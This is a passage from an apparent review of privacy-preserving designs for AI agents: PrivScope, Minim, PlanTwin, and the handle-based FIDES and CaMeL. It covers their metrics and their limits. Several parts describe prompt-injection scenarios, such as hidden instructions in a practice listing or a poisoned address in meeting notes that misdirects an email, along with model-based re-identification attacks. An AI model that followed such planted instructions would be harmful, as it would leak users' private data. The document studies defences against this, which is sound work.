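If the 92% is right, it seems alarming, because PrivScope released no profile facts, so the leaks must have come from earlier tasks. But most of the stored facts that got through were probably also in the current request. A separate measure, injected leakage, counts only stored facts that the user did not mention in that request, and it fell from 5.1% without protection to 0.3% with PrivScope. The unprotected rate was already low, so the test included few leftover facts for PrivScope to catch.

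### Results with five local models

The 0.3% figure for injected leakage comes from the main test with Llama 3.2. In a later comparison of five local models, Seeam and colleagues report 0.0% for all five, including Llama 3.2. The later test made no cloud calls, but this does not explain the difference, because leakage is measured on the text before it leaves the device.

The researchers may have generated new drafts for the second test. The results for the prompted rewrite also changed. The attacking model recovered 39.6% of private values with Llama 3.2 in the main test, but at least 43.4% with every local model in the second. The two results for PrivScope support a claim of almost no injected leakage, but the 0.0% does not guarantee that there will be none.

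With PrivScope, recovery of private values was fairly stable across the five local models, ranging from 19.4% to 23.8%. The share of tasks that revealed at least one sensitive fact varied much more, from 50% to 97%. Each local model both wrote the draft and helped filter it, so longer or more specific drafts gave PrivScope more to remove. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, wrote such long drafts that filtering took 9.65 seconds, longer than with any of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

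### Stronger attackers and better rewriting prompts

In the attack test, one model tried to infer the user's private values from a single filtered request, and a second model scored its guesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini were each used for both tasks, and the researchers averaged the results. A real provider could use a stronger model and combine many requests from the same account.

A filter can look much safer against one attacking model than against another. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, gave attacking models web search and 53 interview transcripts whose speakers an earlier attack had identified. After Presidio had processed the transcripts, GPT-5.1 still identified 26 speakers and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40. Booking requests are much shorter than interviews, so these rates do not carry over to PrivScope.

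The comparison with prompted rewriting also depends on the prompt. Seeam and colleagues told the local model to keep helpful details and make the request specific, and mentioned privacy only briefly. They write that this rewriting increased injected leakage, but their figures show that leakage fell from 5.1% to 3.1%.

Other prompts have given quite different results. Li and colleagues found that the attackers identified 11–18 of the 53 speakers when the prompt was a short instruction to anonymise the interviews, and 23–33 when it was detailed and also listed what to preserve.

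Huang, Cao and Yang tested PUFT, which prompts a local model to identify the task, sort the sensitive details by whether the task needs them, and rewrite the request. With Llama 3.1 8B, PUFT left at least one unneeded sensitive detail in 5.1% of general requests, compared with 89.6% for Presidio. This measure mainly detects exact or close wording. When a judging model also checked for indirect clues, it found some kind of leak in 70.4% of PUFT's rewrites and 86.2% of Presidio's. A more careful prompt might therefore have narrowed PrivScope's lead, although it would not have provided fixed rules such as the ban on units of unknown origin.

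### What PrivScope does not cover

PrivScope covers searches that return options, such as a list of dentists, but not lookups that need an exact identifier. For example, if the user asked about the status of an insurance claim and the cloud model needed the member number to find it, the lookup would fail because the binding table would keep that number on the device.

PrivScope also does not control what the agent later sends to the booking site. Seeam and colleagues leave that to systems based on contextual integrity.

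The threat model also does not include prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in a practice's listing led the local model to copy the user's medical history into a web form, PrivScope would not check the form, because it filters only requests to the cloud model.

Seeam and colleagues do not treat information implied by the task itself as over-disclosure. Someone who asks for a dentist reveals that they want dental care, which is usually harmless. But if the user asks for a sexual health clinic, the type of clinic may be the most sensitive fact in the request, and the cloud model cannot do the search without it.

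## Minim: filtering the screen before a remote model sees it

PrivScope filters requests that a local model has written for a cloud model, but many agents that operate a browser or desktop have no such request. At each step, the device sends the current screen, including whatever happens to be open, to a remote model, which returns the next click or keystroke. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a filter for these screens. Minim, the minimiser, runs on the user's device. The processor is the remote model, whose operator is honest-but-curious.

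### What the remote model receives

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena*, a set of test websites for agents. At each step the agent receives the page's address, the open tabs and the contents of the current tab. The contents can be a screenshot, the page's code or an accessibility tree, which is a compact structured description of the page. Each element in the tree has a role, such as button or link, as well as its text and properties.

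An agent that sends its screen to a remote model to answer one email may also send a verification code from a notification and text from other windows. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) reports that 79.2% of the private items in its tests entered the agent's context, and that the agent's final action disclosed a private item in 46.8% of tasks. The first rate is a share of items and the second a share of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. If the model is remote, an item has already crossed the privacy boundary once it enters the context, even if the final action doesn't disclose it.

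A filter cannot delete everything private, because the model must name an element to act on it. In WebArena, the command "click [1582]" presses "Add to Cart" because the observation lists that button under the number 1582. Without that line, the model could not refer to the button. A filter can remove a text field's contents and leave the field usable, as long as it keeps the field's role and number.

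### Two scores for each element

Minim gives every element a sensitivity score s and a necessity score n, both from 0 to 10. Sensitivity measures how harmful disclosure would be, whatever the task. Necessity measures how much the current task depends on the element. A fixed rule then decides:

```
remove      if n < 1
abstract    if n ≥ 1 and s ≥ 5
keep        if n ≥ 1 and s < 5
```

Minim abstracts data more crudely than the Data Abstraction Firewall does. In the tests, it replaces an element's sensitive text with a marker such as "[REDACTED]" but keeps the element's role.

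Suppose a user asks the agent to book the three o'clock slot on Thursday, and the dental practice's page is open. The scores below are invented to illustrate the rule:

| Element | Sensitivity | Necessity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button "Thursday 15:00" | 1 | 10 | Kept |
| Heading "Choose a time" | 0 | 5 | Kept |
| Insurance field, already filled in | 8 | 7 | Field kept, number replaced |
| Notification with a verification code | 10 | 0 | Removed |
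| Browser tab "Your test results" | 8 | 0 | Removed |
| Link "Terms of use" | 1 | 0 | Removed |

The remote model can still choose the button and detect that the insurance field exists. Minim removes the code and the link because the task doesn't need them, regardless of how sensitive they are. In their illustration, Yu and colleagues describe an unneeded verification code as abstracted, although their rule would remove it.

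If the site later asked for the code, its necessity would rise and Minim would abstract it. The remote model's input would then show that a code had arrived but not the code itself, so the model could not type it. A program on the device would have to fill it in, and Minim does not include one.

The filter covers only the screen. The remote model also receives the user's instruction, which may name a clinic or a condition.

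### Learning the scores

The scoring model is a small neural network, not a language model. It represents each element by its text, properties and position in the tree, and lets neighbouring elements influence one another's scores. This helps because a word like "Confirm" means little without the form around it.

Yu and colleagues trained it on accessibility trees paired with tasks, with both scores labelled for every element. Training penalises the difference between predicted and labelled scores, and multiplies each necessity error by a weight:

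```
weight = 1 + (s / 10) × (1 − n / 10)
```

Here s and n are the labels. An error on a verification code that the task does not need (s = 10, n = 0) counts twice as much as an error on a harmless heading. If the task needs the code (n = 10), the weight is one. This trains the network especially to avoid giving a high necessity score to something sensitive and irrelevant.

On the sensitivity scale, generic buttons score 1, public usernames 4, real names and phone numbers 7, and private messages and home addresses 8. Necessity labels are always 0, 5 or 10. Yu and colleagues do not say who or what assigned the labels. The training data contain about 5.4 million labelled elements, so people probably did not judge them one by one.

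### Tests on stored screens

The dataset has 150 different trees and 27 types of task, such as replying to an email or adding a product to a cart. Yu and colleagues inserted invented codes, password prompts, message notifications and email previews, then combined trees and tasks into 5,403 cases. They held back 662 for testing and used four measures:

- **Elements kept** is the share of elements left on the screen, including abstracted ones.
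- **Critical content** is the share of elements labelled essential to the task that remain in some form.
- **Critical controls** is the same share for interactive elements only, such as buttons and fields.
- **Leakage** covers elements that remain although the labels call them irrelevant. Each counts by its sensitivity multiplied by the length of its text, with a reduced length for most abstracted text. The total is then divided by the total for the unfiltered screens, so sending everything scores 1.

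The comparison included seven openly available language models, which received written scoring instructions but no training on the labels. These are the results for four of them:

| Filter | Elements kept | Critical content | Critical controls | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minim | 12.0% | 94.9% | 99.3% | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3N-E4B | 25.8% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 0.194 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 0.206 |
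| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.7% | 96.3% | 99.4% | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.5% | 96.6% | 99.6% | 0.312 |

Minim lost about 5% of critical content and under 1% of critical controls. The losses were in tasks that involve finding or reading information, where it retained 91.6% of critical content. It lost none in purchase, voting and security tasks.

Keeping only 12% of elements is less drastic than it sounds, because 85.9% of elements in the training data are labeled irrelevant. A page in this dataset has roughly 1,100 elements, many of them containers and repeated text.

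The language models kept 26–35% of elements and leaked two to three times as much as Minim. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, leaked the most. Part of Minim's advantage probably comes from training on labels that follow the same scheme as the test. The cut-off may also contribute. Minim keeps any element with a necessity score of at least 1, but the instructions to the language models define a score of 1 as "pure noise". If Yu and colleagues applied the same cut-off to the language models, it would have kept elements that those models had correctly marked as useless.

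Leakage by site was 0.9% of the unfiltered amount for shopping, 1.9% for Gmail and 13.5% for Reddit, where personal details are mixed into ordinary posts. Minim also suppressed more than 99.9% of the inserted codes, passwords and message notifications. The training data contained the same kinds of insertion, so this result is weaker evidence that Minim would suppress notifications in unfamiliar formats.

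The Gmail cases make up 472 of the 662 tests, but WebArena, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe it, has no email site. Yu and colleagues do not explain where the Gmail pages came from.

### How much the sensitivity score contributes

Yu and colleagues attribute the low leakage to combining the two scores. A filter that kept the most necessary 20% of elements had a leakage score of 0.203, twice Minim's, but it also kept more of each screen.

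In a more informative test, they changed every abstraction to full release, so that only the necessity score affected the outcome. Leakage rose only slightly, from 0.1010 to 0.1014. When they instead removed the elements that would have been abstracted, leakage fell to 0.0989, but the share of critical controls retained also fell, from 99.3% to 96.5%.

Abstraction barely changes the leakage score because the score excludes sensitive text that the task needs, and Minim mostly abstracts that kind of text. Hiding the insurance number in the dentist example would not improve the score. The test therefore supports abstraction as a way to keep controls that strict removal would lose, but it does not measure how much privacy abstraction adds. The sensitivity labels may still help during training, through the weights, but Yu and colleagues report no version trained without them.

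One result does not fit the definition of leakage. Keeping the 20% of elements with the lowest sensitivity scores gave a leakage of 0.380, worse than the 0.197 for a random 20%. Since leakage is multiplied by sensitivity, keeping the least sensitive elements should have given a leakage close to zero. Either the predicted sensitivity was badly wrong for some elements or the calculation differed from its description.

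### From retained elements to completed tasks

Yu and colleagues measured which labelled elements remained after filtering, but they did not run an agent on the filtered screens. They counted an abstracted element as fully retained. For example, one of the 27 task types is to extract a verification code. Minim could replace the code with "[REDACTED]" and receive full marks, although the remote model could not report the code. Private messages score 8 for sensitivity, so the rule could also blank the email that a user wants summarised.

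Live tests of related designs show that filtering can lower task success. *CORE* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides a phone screen's element list into blocks. A local model ranks the blocks, and the cloud model receives the top one and can request more. On 143 tasks, the best pairing of local and cloud models sent 55.6% fewer elements, and success fell from 74.1% to 69.2%. When the cloud model could not request more blocks, success dropped to 36.4%. Minim's remote model cannot request missing elements either, but it may need to less often because Minim selects individual elements from the whole screen.

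Such requests weaken the boundary, as escalation does in AirGapAgent. Filtering by relevance alone also protects privacy unevenly. On the harder of CORE's two test sets, the number of sensitive elements sent fell by 38.8% overall, but by only 11.8% for finance and security.

### Screenshots

Minim needs an accessibility tree, but most current phone agents rely mainly on screenshots, according to *PriMobiBench* (2026). A filter for screenshots must first find the elements in the image. *PerceptFence* (2026) points out that text recognition adds errors, and a filter cannot recognise a code that text recognition has garbled.

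Photos, faces and product recommendations are private too. In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) put known private facts into apps and had a judging model look for them in the screenshots from 28 tasks. Their leakage score, which counts only facts irrelevant to the task, was 0.766 without protection and 0.752 when they replaced only sensitive text. CAPED works out locally which app and subject the task needs, then masks unrelated text and images on screens such as galleries and chat lists. This lowered the score to 0.268, counting only completed tasks. A version that masked content without considering the task scored 0.028 but completed nine of the 28.

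On 116 ordinary phone tasks, CAPED reduced completion from 66.4% to 55.2%. Shen and colleagues inspected the 19 tasks that failed only with the filter and found that a masked control was seldom the main cause. More often, the altered screen led the agent to take a different path or run out of steps, and some failures came from the test environment. Most of these failures would not show up in the percentage of buttons retained, which is 99.3% for Minim.

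### Errors over many steps

A small error rate matters more over a long task. Suppose each step needs one particular control, and the filter keeps it 99.3% of the time. If errors were independent, the filter would keep every needed control in a 20-step task about 87% of the time (0.993²⁰). In practice, errors are likely to repeat, because if the agent retries with the same page and task, Minim will give the same button the same score and remove it again.

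*CAMP* (2026) notes that some agent software sends the whole conversation history with every call, so a private item that the filter misses reaches the provider again each time. A provider that stores prompts can keep the item after receiving it once, but each repeat creates another chance for it to be stolen or exposed by a faulty log.

Details can accumulate across screens, as they do across tool calls, but Minim evaluates each screen separately. Yu and colleagues do not address cumulative leakage or prompt injection. Filtering a screen also does not stop the agent from opening more private pages, the problem *GapLeak* addresses.

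### What element counts and layout reveal

An abstracted element still reveals its role and position. For example, five redacted entries under "Current prescriptions" on a pharmacy page reveal to the remote model that the user takes several medicines. Removing the entries hides more, but if the remaining elements keep their original numbers, a jump from 14 to 22 shows that elements were removed. Renumbering would prevent this, as long as the device could translate the model's clicks back to the original elements.

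In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) recovered names from redacted PDF files using tiny shifts in character positions. An accessibility tree without coordinates avoids this leak, but a screenshot with a tightly fitted mask still shows roughly how long the hidden text is.

*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) measured how much such clues reveal. Its filter replaces personal details in screenshots with placeholders that the device later fills in, as PAAC does with text, and uses the same placeholder when a detail reappears. Two models that tried to reconstruct the hidden values got 1.3–1.6% exactly right from a single view and 2.7–3.0% from five turns. Text that the filter missed exposed more values. When values left fully or partly visible are also counted, 12–22% leaked over five turns, depending on the language and the reading model.

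Even perfect detection would not remove every clue to the private values. In *TRAP* (2026), a filter that used the correct labels for every private field still fell short of a perfect privacy score. Some masks left fragments visible, and some hidden values could be inferred from fields that were not private. For example, an age and a birth month help reconstruct a date of birth.

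## PlanTwin: planning over a description without the contents

Minim removes most of a screen, but the remote model still reads the text of many remaining elements. PlanTwin sends none of the original text. The cloud model plans work on the user's files from a standardised description of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues presented the design in *PLANTWIN* in March 2026 and later published a revised version in *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing*.

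PlanTwin's main example is an agent that works on a folder of code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A sandbox can limit which files and network addresses the agent reaches, but the cloud model still receives the contents of the permitted files. In PlanTwin, the minimiser runs on the user's machine and the processor is the cloud model, called the planner. The planner's operator is honest-but-curious and may combine what it receives with outside knowledge, such as public code repositories.

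### From files to a graph

PlanTwin converts each file into a description in four local stages:

1. **Extract types.** Fixed rules or a small local model assign the file one of six kinds, such as code file, document, log or container of secrets. They also record what the file is useful for, such as comparing or summarising.
2. **Redact.** Pattern matching and keyword rules remove names, email addresses, file paths, passwords and similar details.
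3. **Put values into coarse ranges.** A size becomes small, medium or large, and a date becomes today, recent or stale.
4. **Project onto a fixed schema.** A schema is a set list of fields. The program fills in these fields and discards everything else, including the filename and all free text.

The planner receives the descriptions as a graph. Each file is a node with a neutral name such as artifact_17, and typed edges show relations such as dependency, similarity or conflict between files. The neutral names work as handles, which other designs use to defend against injected instructions.

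Fixed rules worked better than a small model for the first stage. In the revised version, Yu and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-2B there, and plan quality fell by 0.10–0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale with three of the four planners. The small model sometimes gave different files the same label, for example by classifying both a settings file and a log as structured records.

### Comparing two code modules

In the paper's example, a developer asks for a security review of an authentication module and a comparison with the payment module. The folder contains the two code files, a settings file with live API keys, and a version history with developers' names. The planner receives two code-file nodes labelled "authentication module" and "payment module", a node for a container of secrets, and a few edges.

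The planner cannot open a file or run code of its own. It can only request operations from a fixed list, and each step of its plan names an operation and the objects to use. Here the plan might be:

1. Audit artifact_1 for security issues.
2. Audit artifact_2 for security issues.
3. Compare the two sets of findings.
4. Write an anonymised summary of the differences.

For each step, a local program called the gatekeeper checks that the list allows the operation for that kind of file, that the result would stay within a disclosure budget, and that a person has approved the step if the rules require it. Local tools then run the operation on the real files. The result passes through stages two to four before the planner receives it, so the planner might learn that one module has a serious flaw without seeing the faulty line.

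The local tools therefore do all the work that depends on the contents. A cloud model may be much better at finding flaws in code than anything on the developer's machine, but PlanTwin uses it only to choose and order the steps. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar limitation in their placeholder system, PAAC. If PAAC hides the places in a travel request and the agent has no map or flight search, the cloud model cannot use information from its training about those places instead.

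The published algorithm sends the planner only the graph and the list of operations. But the planner also needs the user's goal, and a request that named a client would have to be filtered separately.

Keeping file contents from the planner also protects it from instructions hidden in the files. Those instructions could still mislead a local model in the first stage, so PlanTwin cross-checks the model's labels with fixed rules and sends uncertain ones for review.

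### How much one operation should do

An operation such as "process the project" is too coarse, because if it were the only one available, the local side would have to do nearly all the reasoning. "Read line 42" is too fine, because the planner could request one line after another until it had the whole file. "Audit this module" lies between the two and lets the planner organise the work without inspecting the contents.

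One of PlanTwin's eight operations compares two structured objects and returns which fields differ, but not their values. The revised version of the paper considers a coarser alternative that returns only whether the objects are consistent. This reveals less per call, but whenever the objects are inconsistent, the planner has to make another call to find the problem, so the total disclosure may be higher.

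A finer version could split the operation into one that compares structure and one that compares values. The planner cannot determine in advance which it needs and tends to call both. In a pilot with five tasks per version, the split raised plan quality by 0.6 percentage points and the share of the budget used by 12 percentage points. That is too few tasks to show whether the gain in quality was real.

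The eight operations only read and analyse files, so the gatekeeper never requested human approval in the 60 test tasks. An agent that can also edit files or send requests to outside services would need approval more often.

### Why harmless answers add up

The gatekeeper lets the planner choose which questions to ask, whereas AirGapAgent fixes its selection before the other side asks anything. Suppose the planner asks about one of 40 files in a folder. No single answer identifies the file, but together they can. Learning that it is a document leaves perhaps 15 candidates, learning that it is a requirements specification leaves three, and learning that it contains tables and dates leaves one.

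*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional leakage and studies it among several agents that each hold part of a private fact. *CAMP* addresses a similar problem in ordinary conversations by recording every personal detail the user has mentioned and intervening when the combination could identify the user. A filter that checks each message separately would let those details through.

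Agents can disclose private data early in a conversation rather than gradually. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 conversations among agents for up to 20 turns. Of 311 first disclosures of a protected value through the agents' behaviour, 60.5% happened between the first and third turns. Across all channels, the value was disclosed in 25.9% of turns that asked an agent to confirm something, compared with 0.9–2.7% of other kinds of turn. These results suggest that a limit which takes effect only late in a conversation would miss many disclosures. They concern a single protected value, so they do not rule out identification from many harmless details.

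### The disclosure budget

PlanTwin gives each field a price that reflects how much it helps to identify a file. Yu and colleagues include this sample object:

| Field | Value | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Document | 0.5 |
| Semantic class | Requirements specification | 2 |
| Contains | Tables, dates, constraints | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Usable for | Comparing, extracting constraints | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Freshness | Recent | 0.5 |
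| Sensitivity | Restricted | 1 |
| Size | Medium | No price |
| Confidence | 0.86 | No price |
| **Total** | | **8** |

Each typed edge adds another 3, because relations between files are highly identifying. One edge would bring the total to 11. Sending the same field again adds nothing.

The gatekeeper permits a release only if:

```
B(o) + Δ(o) ≤ τ(o)
```

B(o) is the total weight of the fields the planner already has about object o, Δ(o) is the weight of the new fields, and τ(o) is the limit on the total for that object. Suppose the limit is 8. The planner first receives only the kind, which has a weight of 0.5. An audit then requires the semantic class and both "usable for" tags, which brings the total to 3.5. A comparison requires the three "contains" tags, which brings it to 6.5. If the planner then requests an operation that reveals an edge, the gatekeeper refuses because the total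 would rise to 9.5.

This accounting has a gap because two fields, size and confidence, don't count against the budget. Size has only three values, but a confidence score with two decimal places has about a hundred. If the planner receives an exact score such as 0.86, that score may help distinguish a file more than its kind does.

The disclosure weights also affect plan quality. In the revised version, three other sets of weights lowered it from 0.808 to between 0.656 and 0.726. Yu and colleagues had adjusted the limits to compensate and predicted a change of less than 0.05. They describe the weights as a heuristic and recommend keeping them or recalibrating them for other tasks.

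### Anonymity and unlinkability

Yu and colleagues set two formal privacy goals. The first, (k, δ)-anonymity, limits the chance that the planner's operator correctly guesses which real file a description refers to:

```
P(correct guess) ≤ 1/k + δ = η / (η + k − 1)
```

Here k is the minimum number of files that match everything disclosed about the target. The proof assumes that these files are equally likely to be the target before the operator uses any outside knowledge, and that the outside evidence is at most η times as likely for one matching file as for another. With k = 15, the bound is 6.7% if the operator has no useful outside knowledge (η = 1) and 26.3% if η = 5. The proof takes k as given, so it offers no protection to a file whose description is unique.

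The second goal, ε-unlinkability, concerns whether the operator can tell that the same file appeared in two sessions:

```
ln [ P(says "same" | same file) / P(says "same" | different files) ] ≤ ε
```

PlanTwin gives each file a new random name in every session, so the operator has to compare descriptions to link a file across sessions. The proof assumes that every possible combination of the shared fields is equally common. Real files are unlikely to meet this assumption, and a file with a rare combination is easier to link.

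If each disclosure uses enough of the budget, ε is at most the budget limit τ. This guarantee is weak at τ = 8, because the operator could still be e⁸, or about 2,981, times as likely to say "same" when the files match as when they differ. A related theorem limits how far the disclosures can narrow the set of matching files, but at τ = 8 it allows the set to shrink from 3,000 files to about one.

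The default prices do not even meet the condition for these results, which is that a field's price must be at least the natural logarithm of the number of values it can take among the files that still match. The field for a file's kind has a price of 0.5, but there are six kinds, and ln 6 is about 1.79. A price of 0.5 would be high enough only if all the files were of one kind, and the example with two modules already includes code files and a container of secrets. The proofs also leave out size, confidence and edges. The revised version states that the cost model is not a formal bound on leakage.

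### The test on 60 tasks

Yu and colleagues wrote 60 synthetic tasks in ten domains, including coding, document review, database administration and responding to security incidents. They planted sensitive items such as API keys, email addresses and internal server names in the files, and checked whether any reached the planner.

Plan quality measures how well the operations that the gatekeeper approved match those the researchers expected. The score is an F1 score, which combines the share of approved operations that were expected with the share of expected operations that were approved. These are the results for the four cloud planners:

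| Planner | Full context | Pattern-based redaction | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |
| Planted items sent | All | 16.5% | None |

With PlanTwin, no planted item reached the planner in any domain. Pattern-based redaction leaked 16.5% overall and 88% in coding tasks, where it missed passwords and connection details written directly into the code. *SlotGuard* describes the same weakness in agent transcripts.

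Redaction produced better plans than full context with three of the four planners. Removing distracting text may have helped, but some of the difference could be chance. With Kimi, redaction scored 0.044 higher than full context and PlanTwin scored 0.035 lower, so chance could account for some of PlanTwin's deficit too. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between PlanTwin and full context with Kimi, but this does not show that the two are equally good, especially with so few tasks.

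The abstract of the March version reports "less than 2.2% utility loss", which seems to conflict with these results. That figure comes from a separate test on 58 tasks, in which the researchers switched off individual stages. Plan quality with Kimi was 0.790 without redaction and 0.773 with all four stages, a loss of about 2.2%. The planner received a graph instead of the files in both cases, so the figure excludes any loss from replacing the files with a graph. Replacing full context with PlanTwin lowered plan quality by about 4% with Kimi, from 0.843 to 0.808, and by about 17% with Gemini. The revised abstract gives the 4% figure separately.

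Even the 2.2% is uncertain, because the full pipeline with Kimi scored 0.773 in this test and 0.801 in a test of budget limits. That difference is larger than the one between the versions with and without redaction.

### Planning with a local model only

The six local models that Yu and colleagues tried scored much lower than the cloud planners. The best, the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3-1B, scored 0.567, and 0.578 in a repeat for the revised version. The much larger Qwen3.5-9B scored only 0.531.

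Some of the local models had more trouble with the plan format than with planning itself. When a model did not produce a valid plan, the system substituted a default plan with one operation, which scored 0.283 on average. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.93 on security incidents, higher than PlanTwin with any of the cloud planners. On coding, document review and server operations, its scores were identical to the default plan's, so it probably failed to produce valid plans there. Better control of its output might have narrowed the gap.

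Hand-written keyword rules, with no language model planning the steps, scored 0.653. This beat every local model and came close to PlanTwin with Gemini, which suggests that many of the tasks required little planning.

### A good plan is not a finished task

The plan-quality score compares a plan's operations with the expected ones, so it doesn't show whether the user got a correct result. Suppose the expected operations are an audit, a comparison and a summary, and the plan contains only the first two. Both planned operations are correct and one of the three expected is missing, which gives an F1 score of 0.8. The developer still never receives the summary. A plan could also score 1.0 by listing the right operations and still compare the wrong files.

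*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found only a weak link between plan quality and success, with correlations no stronger than 0.181. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, one type of plan by DeepSeek-V4 received the highest quality rating, 2.84, but succeeded 64% of the time, while another type rated 2.53 succeeded 91% of the time. A judge rated the plans in that study, so the result doesn't transfer directly to PlanTwin's F1 score.

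PAAC's tests, unlike PlanTwin's, measure completed tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that, on 50 airline customer-service tasks without privacy protection, a local 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 49.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 88.7%. PAAC, which combines the two, succeeded 84.7% of the time without protection and 64.7% when it hid details such as names, emails and dates. That 20-point loss is much greater than PlanTwin's loss in plan quality with Kimi, although the designs and tasks differ. Finding out how much PlanTwin's protection lowers task success would require running its plans to the end.

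### Recognising a file from its description

Yu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could match a description to the right file. The attacker has 15 candidate files, knows their properties and picks the closest match. The results depend on how many fields the attacker uses:

| Fields used | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 6.6% |
| Kind | 33.5% |
| Kind and semantic class | 78.6% |
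| All four tested fields | 94.1% |

The four fields are the kind, the semantic class, the "contains" tags and the sensitivity. With 30 candidates, the attacker still found the right file 88.3% of the time. A match could show that a company uses a particular piece of public software with a known flaw, though it does not reveal a password in the file. The revised version therefore states that the graph is "not intrinsically anonymous".

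The researchers ran this attack without budgets. They take the results as evidence that budgets are needed, but they did not measure how well budgets stop the attack. Together, the kind and semantic class use only 2.5 of the budget, so a limit would have to be below 2.5 to keep the attacker from getting both. But the planner also uses the semantic class to distinguish the authentication module from the payment module.

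In a separate test of tighter budgets, plan quality was 0.513 with a quarter of the default limits, 0.639 with half, and 0.801 with three-quarters, the same as with the full limits. The defaults could therefore be a quarter lower without a measurable loss of plan quality on these tasks.

Budgets also run out. Over 58 consecutive tasks without a reset, average plan quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but coding fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because several tasks used the same files. The gatekeeper excluded eight objects entirely. A user who works on the same project every day would face this problem constantly unless the budgets reset, but resetting them would let the planner's operator collect more fields over time.

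Each budget covers one object, so an operator could also stay within every limit by asking a little about many files. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the defence "bounded rather than complete".

### What the structure reveals

No planted item leaked, but the test checked only for the specific strings that the researchers put in the files. A planner that receives an authentication module, a payment module and a container of secrets can infer that the software handles payments and stores credentials. An unusual pattern of dependencies could reveal which framework the project uses. Neither inference would count as a leak in the test.

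*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, describes the same problem in databases. The names of tables and columns show what an organisation records about people, even if no row leaves the database. Attackers have also reconstructed hidden database schemas by asking a model a series of questions.

For personal files, the label itself may be sensitive. If a folder contained a document with the semantic class "divorce petition", the planner's operator would learn the most sensitive fact about it without seeing a name or a date. A broader class such as "legal document" would reveal less, but the planner might be unable to tell the petition from a lease. Yu and colleagues limit the types of edge in the graph and count each one against a disclosure budget, but they say that removing all structural information would make the graph less useful for planning.

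## FIDES and CaMeL: planning with values the planner cannot read

PlanTwin gives each file a neutral name so that a cloud model can plan without reading the file. Other designs use such names, called handles, to defend against prompt injection meant to make an agent leak private data. A handle stands for a stored value, which a model can pass on without reading. A planner that receives only handles cannot follow an instruction hidden in the text they stand for. In these designs, data cross the boundary when a tool acts. The minimiser is mostly ordinary software that stores the values and checks each tool call.

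### Two models and a controller

The idea goes back to Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant into a privileged model, a quarantined model and a controller. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and chooses actions. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is an ordinary program that runs the actions and stores the results. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

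1. The planner requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The planner requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The planner tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

An instruction in the email may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for sending anything. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and an attacker can still trick the user. For example, the summary might include instructions to paste a block of encoded private text into a website.

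Google DeepMind researchers later found another weakness. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the model may return the attacker's address. The planner's steps are still correct, but the document goes to the wrong person.

### Writing the plan as a program

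CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this problem. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the planner turns the request into a short program before it receives any data. For a reminder to Bob, the program might be:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow")
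```

A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The address came from an email that an outsider could have written, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. If the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the resulting property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can select a branch already in the program but cannot add a new action. The drawback is that the planner must anticipate every step and know the format of each tool's output in advance. If an email shows that the task requires an extra lookup, an ordinary agent can add one, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allows for it.

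*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one step at a time. FIDES hides a tool result behind a handle only when showing it would tighten the restrictions on the planner's context. The planner can open the handle later, but those restrictions then apply for the rest of the task.

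### How labels combine

FIDES attaches two labels to each value. The confidentiality label lists who may receive it. The integrity label records whether it is trusted or could contain an outsider's input. If a value z comes from x and y, its labels are:

```
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted
```

For example, suppose Anna, her doctor and her dentist may read one file, while Anna, her dentist and her insurer may read another. Only Anna and her dentist may receive a summary of both.

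A model's output can depend on anything in its context, so FIDES gives the output the combined labels of the whole context. This is safe but coarse, since one untrusted email makes every later output untrusted. Handles avoid this by keeping the email out of the context. If the agent saves a summary for a later request, it must save its labels too.

Before a tool acts, FIDES can apply two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the decision to call the tool must come from a trusted context.
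- **Permitted flow:** every recipient must be on the data's list of readers.

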